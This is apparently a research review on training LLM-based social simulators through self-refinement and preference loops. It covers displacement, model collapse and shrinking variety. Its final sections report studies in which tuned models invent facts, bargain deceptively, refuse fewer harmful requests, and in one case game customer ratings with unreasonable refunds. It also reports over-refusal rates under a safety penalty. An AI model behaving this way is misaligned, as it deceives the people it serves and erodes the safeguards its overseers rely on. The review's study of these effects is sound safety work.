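Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO when the preferred response scored clearly higher and SFT on the preferred response when the scores were close. It beat plain DPO on three benchmarks, all graded by language models. MixDPO measures closeness by scores, not wording, so VR²T would have to score its rewrites to use it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers still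 disagree about what kind of similarity matters. Other papers change the loss. For example, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of distance from the reference model.

The preferred text can also differ from the rejected text by design. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to prefer, after a faulty step in a solution, a continuation that flags and fixes the error over one that carries on. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K across seven models. An earlier stage of ordinary step-by-step DPO accounts for 0.90 and 0.31 of those points, so the correction stage added little. Correction training of this kind would also suit a simulator badly, because agents would learn to announce mistakes mid-conversation.

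Training can stall over several rounds if the preferred and rejected answers become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that, in models that judge their own answers, the two grew more alike each round until the DPO gradient almost vanished. It uses past and future versions of the model to keep them distinct. This growing similarity may be another reason why VR²T's DPO gains levelled off after two or three rounds.

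The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that under GRPO, the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces this partly to wrong answers that resemble right ones. Ditto puts drafts and their rewrites in the same GRPO group, so it could have the same problem.

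With any method, a simulator can record the average log-ratio of the rewrites during training. This adds almost no work, because the tuner already computes the log-ratios for the loss. If the average falls, someone should read a sample of the tuned model's new responses to see what has replaced the rewrites.

### Two methods in which DPO helped

DPO has worked well in some loops that train on a model's own refinements. The designs of these loops may explain why, although neither of the experiments below tested for displacement.

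Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, trained two models together, an actor that solves mathematics problems and a critic that comments on the solutions. Their method, DPSDP (direct policy search by dynamic programming), samples eight alternatives at each step and uses an answer key to pair one that leads to a right answer with one that leads to a wrong answer. Because both alternatives come from the same step, a DPO pair can contain two separate revisions of the same draft, but never a draft and its own revision.

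With Ministral-8B, training raised the accuracy of the actor's first answers on MATH 500 from 55.8% to 58.2%. Taking a majority vote among the trained actor's first answer and four revisions raised accuracy further, to 63.2%. A vote among five independent first answers reached only 59.2%, so revising did help. But a simulator would mostly benefit from the smaller, 2.4-point gain from training.

Before DPSDP, Yuan and Xie also trained the models with SFT on 381,000 examples of feedback and corrections from much larger models. Without this stage, DPSDP lowered first-answer accuracy on MATH 500 to 52.6%, although it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.4% to 90.6%. The models therefore learned only partly from their own corrections.

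*Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to VR²T with its EVOLVE method. Llama-3.1-8B first learned from an existing preference dataset, then answered new prompts and rewrote each answer three times in a row. A separate reward model scored all four versions, and the scores determined the preference pairs for the next round. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark in which a language model compares answers, while MATH has an answer key.

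| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, first answer | AlpacaEval 2, after three rewrites | MATH, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.9% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| After training on existing pairs | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| After one round on its own rewrites | 32.7% | 50.2% | 46.1% |
| After two rounds | 45.0% | 62.3% | 48.7% |

Both first answers and revisions improved, and the gain on MATH can't come from pleasing a judge. The SFT stage had already made preferred responses more likely, which may have limited displacement. Using several successive rewrites may also have helped, because they are more likely than one light edit to produce a response that differs clearly from the original.

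EVOLVE also combines DPO with a second loss that trains the model to revise. The main term of this second loss is $(\tfrac12 - \beta\,[g(r') - g(r)])^2$, with the draft included in the prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term is smallest when the gap is 5, and pushing the draft down further increases it. At the gap of 10 in the example above, it is as large as at the start. This can't be a full safeguard, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement with IPO, a DPO variant with a similar squared loss.

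Zeng and colleagues also ran EVOLVE without the reward model, always treating the fourth version as better than the first. After two rounds, the first-answer score on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4%, compared with 45.0% when the reward model chose the pairs. VR²T also assumes that a response is better after a single rewrite, so scoring its rewrites before pairing them could improve its results considerably.

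## How variety shrinks over rounds of self-training

Scoring the rewrites before training on them would keep out bad ones but wouldn't protect variety, because good responses can still be too much alike. A model that trains on its own output also tends to lose rare responses, even without filtering or correction. Suppose one unemployed welder in a hundred would turn down any job that starts on a Monday. In 100 simulated responses, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that this refusal never appears. If it doesn't, a model fitted exactly to those responses gives it a probability of zero, so it can't return in later rounds.

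### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest version of this process uses a bell curve. Draw $M$ samples from it and fit a new curve with the samples' mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Then draw $M$ samples from the new curve, and so on. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fit comes out a little too narrow. After $t$ rounds the expected variance is

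$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $M = 100$, about 60% of the variance is left after 50 rounds. With $M = 1{,}000$, 95% is left.

Statisticians usually correct for the narrow fit by dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any single run still goes to zero. The average stays constant because a few runs in which the variance grows make up for the many in which it shrinks. Without the correction, the average also overstates how much variance a typical run keeps. After 50 rounds with 100 samples each, the average is 60% of the original variance, but a typical run keeps only about 36%.

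Suresh and colleagues also calculated how likely a word is to survive repeated rounds of self-training. If it appears $\lambda$ times in the original data, its chance of surviving $k$ rounds is at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. For ten rounds, that is at least about 10% for a word that appeared once and 63% for one that appeared ten times. They conclude that forgetting is slow when the dataset is large, but a simulator's correction data may contain only a few hundred responses, with most unusual behaviours appearing once or twice. The calculations also assume that the model is refitted from scratch, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned a great deal, so they don't predict how fast a real loop would lose variety.

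### Throwing away the original data or keeping it

The best-known experiment on language models is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to produce, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

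Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses rare cases, and in late collapse its output hardly resembles the original data. Early collapse is the more likely problem for a simulator, since late collapse would be easy to notice. Part of the narrowing may also have come from beam search, the method the models used to generate text, which searches for highly probable continuations.

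Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments usually discard the old data in every round. They trained small language models on children's stories for several rounds. The error on held-out stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

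They explain the difference with linear regression. The error of the first fit counts as one unit. If new data replaces old data, each round adds another unit, so the error reaches 50 units after 50 rounds. If the data accumulates, the output of round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the dataset and adds $1/i^2$ units, so the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. A larger dataset alone doesn't cap the error. If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the error reaches about 4.5 units after 50 rounds and keeps rising.

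Their experiment with images of faces is less reassuring. The model trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women after several rounds, but it no longer seemed to produce faces with glasses or accessories. A simulated population could similarly keep its age groups and occupations while losing the people who do something unusual.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse and argues that the worst predictions depend on deleting all real data, which AI companies don't do. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both papers can be right, because a model's error may stop falling without growing indefinitely.

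The advice to keep the original data is hard to follow in VR²T because the training set contains no human responses when language models fill all the roles. The nearest substitute is to keep the old corrections and start each round's adapter from the original model.

### What a verifier changes

Newer work asks what happens when a verifier filters the data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove for linear regression that filtering can turn collapse into improvement, because the verifier adds outside information in every round. In the long run, however, the model converges on what the verifier believes. Without random noise, and in its simplest form, the process is

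$$\theta_t - \theta_c = \rho^t(\theta_0 - \theta_c)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model's estimate after $t$ rounds, $\theta_c$ is the verifier's belief, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose real welders accept work at an average of 1,700 euros a month, simulated welders at an average of 2,000, and the verifier rates 1,600 as most plausible. If $\rho = 0.8$, the simulated average falls to 1,705 after six rounds, 5 euros above the real one. After 20 rounds it is 1,605, which is 95 euros too low. A researcher who stopped after four rounds, as in the VR²T test, would see only improvement.

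Yi and colleagues found the same early gains and plateau in two larger experiments. In one, a small language model summarised news articles over 15 rounds and trained on the best eighth of its summaries. The summaries improved and then levelled off. Without filtering, they neither improved nor collapsed. In the other, an image model started with 500 handwritten digits and trained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that looked most real. Its images became nearly as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real digits, but with weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed.

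The digit experiment also shows how a filter can reduce variety. The verifier disproportionately rejected kinds of images that were harder to generate, so Yi and colleagues selected the best tenth separately for each digit to keep the easy digits from crowding out the rest. A simulator could similarly take a fixed number of responses from each type of persona, though that wouldn't protect variety within a type.

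### How scores rise while variety falls

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the effect on variety directly. In each round, someone picks responses from the model's output, favouring those with a high reward $q(r)$, and the next model trains on the picks. If the picker chooses from a very large number of responses each time, the probability of a response after $t$ rounds is

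$$\pi_t(r) \propto \pi_0(r)\, e^{t\,q(r)}$$

The average reward rises until only the responses with the highest reward are left. The table applies this formula to an invented case in which 50% of welders respond to a low offer by negotiating politely, 30% accept curtly, and 20% walk away without a reason. The verifier rates the polite response most plausible and gives the three responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively.

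| Round | Negotiate | Accept curtly | Walk away | Average reward | Chance that two agents respond alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 | 38% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.78 | 51% |
| 2 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 0.87 | 65% |
| 4 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0.96 | 85% |

All three responses are valid, and their original proportions were correct. The verifier's preference for politeness is also reasonable, since politeness is the most common reaction. But rewarding the most typical response every time does harm, because polite responses grow from a majority to nearly all of the output.

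Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds of training on curated output are equivalent to one round of ordinary preference training with a penalty of $1/t$ for moving away from the original model, so the penalty weakens with every round. Likewise, when each round of DPO uses the latest model as its reference, $t$ rounds with a given $\beta$ have the same effect in the ideal case as one round with $\beta/t$. Mixing in a fixed share of real data bounds the total change, although the average reward still rises. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to people with differing preferences, and training on curated output alone still ends with the highest-reward responses.

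VR²T's threshold could protect some of this variety, because if all three reactions pass, none is corrected. But if walking away scores just below the threshold, the refiner replaces it, probably with something closer to polite negotiation. A low threshold that rejects only reactions that contradict the profile would be much safer than a high one that also rejects unconvincing performances.

### Why spread matters in a simulation

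A simulated population has to reproduce the differences between people, whereas a chatbot may do its job by giving everyone the same good answer. Suppose the lowest wages that real welders accept are spread evenly between 1,500 and 1,900 euros, while every agent's minimum is exactly 1,700, the same as the real average. If a subsidy raises all offers from 1,650 to 1,750 euros, the share of real welders who accept rises from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the share of agents who accept rises from zero to 100%. The simulation therefore shows four times the real effect.

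Agents are far too uniform even without such a loop. Wang and colleagues report in their discussion of S-Researcher that the variability of agents' responses was 20 to 300 times smaller than that of people's. If these are ratios of variances, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 4 to 17. They recommend involving human participants in any research that depends on individual differences or rare behaviour. A loop that starts from such uniform agents might narrow their responses further, though nothing suggests that VR²T caused the existing gap.

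Much of the gap may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after this training on five collections of conversations. After the training, the models' own replies were very predictable to them, and human replies were much less so. Before it, the two were about equally predictable, as expected if a model's replies vary about as much as people's. But without this training, the models sometimes lost track of the conversation.

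Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. The original model writes several candidate replies, and the assistant model picks one but may not rewrite it. This gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their tests. It suggests that VR²T should replace a bad draft with another of the backbone model's own responses to the same prompt, instead of having a refiner write a new one. To avoid the narrowing in the table above, the simulator should choose at random among the candidates that pass, rather than take the highest-scoring one.

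### Measurements in loops like VR²T

No published study appears to have measured variety over the rounds of a VR²T-type loop. Wang and colleagues tested their loop only with an LLM judge's ratings, which would rise in a case like the one in the table.

The nearest measurement comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026). They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In some runs, the reward came from an LLM judge that compared the model's line with the real one for meaning and completeness. In others, training increased the probability the model assigned to the real line. Two people then compared the models' lines with real ones without knowing which was which.

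| Training | Log-probability of the real line | Preferred to the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning first | −10.2 | 0% |
| SFT on real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and they rose most in the run where the model ended up assigning the lowest probability to real lines. The judge-trained models had become wordy and over-accommodating, even though this judge had access to what the person really said, which VR²T's verifier doesn't. However, the experiment had no refiner and no repeated rounds. A low log-probability also shows only that the model has moved away from human replies, and that could happen without its own replies becoming more alike.

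A judge doesn't always have this effect. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model when a judge, given a user's earlier messages, found the model's reply hard to tell from the user's real one. Both people and language models found the results more human-like than those from training on log-probability. The judge was much larger than the one Gandhi and colleagues used and was asked a different question, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. Still, asking whether this particular person would have written the reply seems better than asking whether the reply is good, because it allows a curt reply to get full marks when the person is curt.

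*CityReal*, a simulator of daily life in Tokyo, comes closest to a working safeguard. Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026), in *CityReal*, adjust their agents' instructions, not their weights, until the population matches official statistics. For each group of similar agents, they calculate the entropy of the agents' decisions, which is high when decisions are spread evenly over many options and zero when everyone does the same. If $h$ is the average ratio of this entropy to its value before any adjustment, they multiply the total error by

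$$1 + \max(0,\ 0.80 - h)$$

The penalty is mild and begins when more than 20% of the entropy is gone. At $h = 0.6$ it raises the error by 20%, so an adjustment that improves the fit by more than about 17% would still be accepted. Comparing with the original agents is a good choice, because a rule that allowed a 20% loss in each round could leave only 41% of the original entropy after four rounds. But the original agents may already be too uniform, so human data would be a better baseline where it exists. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that rare behaviour remains hard to preserve.

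A simulator with too little variety can also harm other models that train in it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained software agents with a simulated user at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The agent that practised with the more predictable user earned higher rewards in training but got worse at its actual task. Raising the temperature is an easy remedy there, but in a social simulation it would mostly make each agent more erratic, not give the simulated people different habits.

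### Drift during a run and drift between rounds

Agents can also drift from their personas during a single simulation, while the model's weights stay fixed. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other. A possible cause, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) also discusses, is that the persona description has less influence as the conversation grows. YuLan-OneSim puts the profile into a new prompt for every action, which may reduce this problem, but an agent's memories can still carry forward earlier out-of-character behavior.

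How far a model drifts from its usual assistant character also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in 100 conversations on each kind of topic, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to that character when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. A simulation of grief may therefore need closer monitoring than one of a job market.

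Training on human data can make simulated speakers more realistic, but it doesn't consistently make them more stable over a simulation. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then simulated whole meetings. They used a classifier to guess which participant each simulated remark was meant to come from, and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of the meeting. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy changed by 0.18 without fine-tuning and 0.05 with it. For Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuning increased the change from 0.04 to 0.09. A second classifier judged whether a remark could have come from the real speaker. Fine-tuning raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's remarks that passed from 26% to 51%, but didn't make that share any steadier over the meeting.

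Restarting the simulation removes drift that built up during a run, but not drift between training rounds, which is in the weights and affects even an agent's first response. To separate the two, a researcher could use the method in *SPASM* (2026): ask each agent about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during a conversation, and measure how far the answers have moved in meaning. Comparing answers within one run shows the drift during that run, while comparing the original and tuned models' opening answers shows the drift from training.

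The researcher would also need to compare agents with each other. If training had given every welder the same polite, reasonable character, none of them would drift during a run, and the simulation would look more stable than before.

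## Losses of honesty and safety after training on simulated feedback or self-made data

Training can also make a model less honest or less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a judge that scores only how believable agents seem wouldn't detect either change. Two studies from autumn 2025 measured these losses. One trained models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and readers, and the other tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. Neither used a refiner, so their results apply only indirectly to VR²T.

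### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with short biographies, who gave their thoughts on both versions and picked one. Some were film characters, such as Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz.

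El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the audience. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is SFT on the version that most people picked. If $a$ is the source text and $m_y$ is the winning message, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

Text feedback (TFB) also trains the model to predict what each person thought of the two versions:

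$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\phi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\phi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $t_i$ is the thoughts of person $i$, and $\lambda$ was 1, so each example contains one message to imitate and 20 reactions to predict. The hope is that learning to predict which claims people like will help the model write better pitches. VR²T uses the reasoner's explanation only to guide the rewrite, whereas TFB trains the model to predict the explanations themselves.

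The simulated people saw the messages but not the source text, so they couldn't penalise invented details. In one example, the description of a watch case didn't mention what it was made of. The untrained model left the material out, but the TFB model advertised the case as soft and flexible silicone.

### How much the harms grew

The tuned models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages from each model for five kinds of harmful content:

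| Content | Model | Untrained | RFT | TFB | Relative change (RFT, TFB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +57.1%, +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +5.7%, +14.0% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +12.5%, +11.9% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +6.2%, +8.5% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +22.3%, +26.8% |
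| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26.2%, +26.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +5.6%, +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +26.5%, +39.8% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +139.2%, +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −14.7%, −28.9% |

The relative changes sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. In the largest, an increase of 188.6%, the number of posts containing disinformation rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches.

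Harm and success don't always rise together, though the paper's name for the pattern, Moloch's Bargain, suggests that success requires the harm. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no more customers. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, though Llama still had a higher rate after training than Qwen did. El and Zou's headline figures also make the link look closer than it was. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with TFB, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported beside it comes from Qwen with RFT.

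If 1.66% of Qwen's social media posts contain an invented figure, then at most 3.32% of pairs include such a post, so no more than 3.32% of the RFT training posts would have contained one even if the audience had picked it every time. The tuned models invented figures more often than that, in 3.97% and 4.79% of posts. The RFT figure is noisy, and TFB trains on more than the winning posts, but the model probably did more than copy the inventions it saw. It may have learned to write more specific and dramatic posts, and then made up specifics when the article didn't supply them. If so, removing every false post from the training data would prevent only part of the harm.

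### Are these measurements sound?

GPT-4o checks for disinformation only by looking for numbers in a text that aren't in the source. This catches a post that raises the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it misses false claims without numbers and flags true figures that the model added from outside the source. GPT-4o checks for populism by looking for charged phrases such as "take back", which a real candidate might well use.

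El and Zou labelled 20 messages by hand for each of the five checks, half of them positive. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs reasonably well, on 18 of 20 messages for four of the checks and 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. But ten negative examples are too few to detect a 1% false-positive rate. For misrepresentation, where the rate before training was about 1% to 2%, false positives at that level would make up a large part of the count.

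El and Zou also tested whether the gains carry over to people. Participants compared pitches from Llama before and after TFB for 49 products, and preferred the tuned model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. The experiment also measured only persuasion. El and Zou point out that real users may know things that let them spot and punish a fabrication, whereas these participants saw only the two pitches.

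The harms depended on the simulated audience more than the gains did. El and Zou repeated their experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The tuned models won even more often on average. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Changing only how the simulated people are described could therefore change the side effects of training.

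### Bargaining for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found a clearer loss of honesty with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over groceries. The reward was the agent's share of the available gain. For example, if a seller would accept $1.00, a buyer would pay up to $2.00, and they agree on $1.70, the seller's reward is 0.7. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest), but training did not use these ratings.

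Training the buyer alone lowered its honesty by about 0.35 points when only the buyer knew the other side's limit. Training the seller alone lowered its honesty by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the algorithm, when only the seller knew the other side's limit. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average sale price exceeded the buyer's limit, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 28 percentage points.

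The judge's standard for dishonesty isn't entirely clear. In one example, the untrained seller opens by offering a "fair price" of $5.50 for salt and gets a 2 for honesty. The trained seller opens with almost the same words, asks for $7.00, and gets a 0. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the trained model's language stays bland while its offers become extreme. Some of the measured dishonesty may therefore be hard bargaining rather than lying, though it is still bad for the buyer.

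Other evidence suggests that such training doesn't always make a model lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* is the most direct test:

 in this 2026 paper, 50 steps of GRPO changed the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, upwards when the reward favoured business results and downwards when it favoured honesty, and neither change was statistically clear. SFT aimed at honesty did make the model lie less often. SFT on examples graded for deception had no clear effect on how often it lied when it had an incentive to, but could make its lies more successful in other dialogues, so counting lies can miss a change for the worse.

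A simulation of people should also include some lying. People bluff when they haggle, and a simulated used-car market in which every seller volunteered the car's faults would be a poor model of a real one. The problem for simulation is that the amount of deception in these experiments depends on what pleases an audience or earns a profit. None of the experiments compares it with how often people deceive each other in the same situation.

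### Safety after training on self-made tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied models that improve themselves without an audience. Most of their results on training concern Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them, while a program checks the solutions. The method does not involve drafting and rewriting. They gave four published models harmful requests before and after this training and measured how often the responses were safe. For RedCode, a set of requests for malicious code, they measured only how often the models refused.

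| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smallest fall on HarmBench was 18 responses out of 400, which could be chance on its own. But safety fell in all 14 comparisons, and SALAD-Bench has over 21,000 requests, so its results are less affected by chance. The training also worked as intended, raising the smaller Coder model's score on the MATH 500 problems from 54.0% to 72.6%.

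To see when the loss happens, Shao and colleagues trained the two 7B models themselves and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. In a simulation loop, testing only after the last round would therefore miss the chance to catch the damage early.

The Absolute-Zero models started from versions of Qwen2.5 without the assistant training that teaches a model to refuse, which makes the results harder to interpret. Some of their early responses may have counted as safe only because they were too muddled to be useful. A more capable model would then look less safe without being any less likely to refuse. This explanation can't account for the fall on RedCode, where irrelevant code doesn't count as a refusal. It also doesn't apply to AgentGen, whose safe rate on 2,000 agent tasks fell too. AgentGen starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which already has assistant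 training, and trains it on planning tasks in environments that a language model made up. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from tasks of increasing difficulty, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5%.

A follow-up, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026), removes most of the doubt. It started with three small instruction-tuned models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of training with Absolute-Zero or a similar method for mathematics, the models refused about 70% to 75%. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

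### Harmless data can do this

Shao and colleagues checked the problems and solutions that Absolute-Zero had generated and found only coding tasks, nothing harmful. They then trained the original 7B Coder model on the correct solutions, using SFT instead of reinforcement learning. Its safe rate fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 70.5% for the original model.

Of the paper's results, this one matters most for VR²T, because VR²T's SFT mode also imitates text produced by a model in the loop. It matches what Hübotter and colleagues saw with other abilities, which suffered more from SFT on successful rewrites than from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow, so training a model hard for any task can overwrite it. That explanation fits the result, but they ran the comparison on one model, call it preliminary, and don't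 report whether the two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts.

Agents can lose safety even when their weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder write down strategies from past tasks and consult them later. The agent refused 99.4% of RedCode requests without these notes in its prompt and 54.4% with them. In a simulated customer service job, another agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested seven models that built up such experience while browsing websites, and none returned to its original level of safety.

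YuLan-OneSim's agents also have memories, so an employer agent that ignores a qualified applicant once without consequences may be more likely to do so again.

### A verifier can't protect what it doesn't score

No published test of VR²T appears to have measured honesty or refusals before and after training. The loop has one advantage over El and Zou's audience, because its verifier sees the prompt as well as the response. Suppose Marek applies for a welding job and the refiner adds ten years of shipyard experience to make his letter more convincing. A verifier that compared the letter with his profile could catch the false claim, but one that judged only whether the letter was natural and persuasive would probably score the false version higher. In VR²T as Wang and colleagues describe it, however, the verifier never sees the rewrite, so it would not check the altered letter at all.

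Refusals are harder to protect. Nobody in a simulated job market asks for malicious code, so the scores can't show whether the model has become more willing to write it. In other scenarios, the loop may train against refusals directly. If a researcher simulates a protection racket and the agent playing the extortionist breaks character to refuse to make threats, the verifier will reasonably give it a low score. The refiner then writes the threat, and DPO makes the refusal less likely. This correction is right for the simulation, but it may also weaken the model's refusals outside it. Nobody has tested how far the effect spreads.

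Choosing the best of several responses can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used a method that automatically redesigns an agent's procedure to score well on coding tasks. The redesigned agent wrote three solutions and chose among them. Its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick more detailed solutions. Refine-n-Judge, which scores responses for completeness, could likewise rank a full answer to a harmful request above a short refusal.

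Including honesty or safety in the score does not ensure that training improves it. In Ditto's experiments, plain GRPO made agents worse at keeping secrets even though the judge scored secrecy. Razin and colleagues found that DPO training meant to increase refusals reduced them. The score has to cover the behaviour, and someone also has to check separately that training had the intended effect.

### Remedies and what they cost

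A common safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which discourages any change, good or bad. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that such a penalty substantially reduced the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful data, but also kept the model from learning tasks that required large departures from its earlier behaviour. Corrections like Marek's require only small departures, so a simulator might still learn them under a fairly strong penalty. A weak penalty may not be enough, since honesty still fell when Miceli-Barone and colleagues used one with a weight of 0.001.

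Liu and colleagues try to penalise only the changes that matter for safety. They use transcoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that contribute most to refusals. These make up less than 2% of the total. If $J(\phi)$ is the ordinary training objective, the new one is

$$J(\phi) - \lambda \sum_{k \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_k(\phi_0)\,\|\,f_k(\phi)\big)$$

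where $S$ is the set of safety features, $f_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, and $\phi_0$ is the original model's weights. Because the comparison is always with the original model, small changes can't add up unnoticed over the rounds. The models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved at their tasks about as much as without the penalty. Adding a safety reward model instead protected refusals less well and reduced the gains.

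Raising the penalty's weight also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues recommend a weight of 0.8 and report only that such over-refusal stays below 18% at that setting, which could still be one harmless request in six. They say their main experiments used a weight of 0.1, but in their own comparison the model refused only about 90% of harmful requests even at 0.5, so it isn't clear which setting produced the main results. With the safety features switched off entirely, the Llama model still refused 48.7% of harmful requests, so about half of its refusals don't depend on the features being protected.

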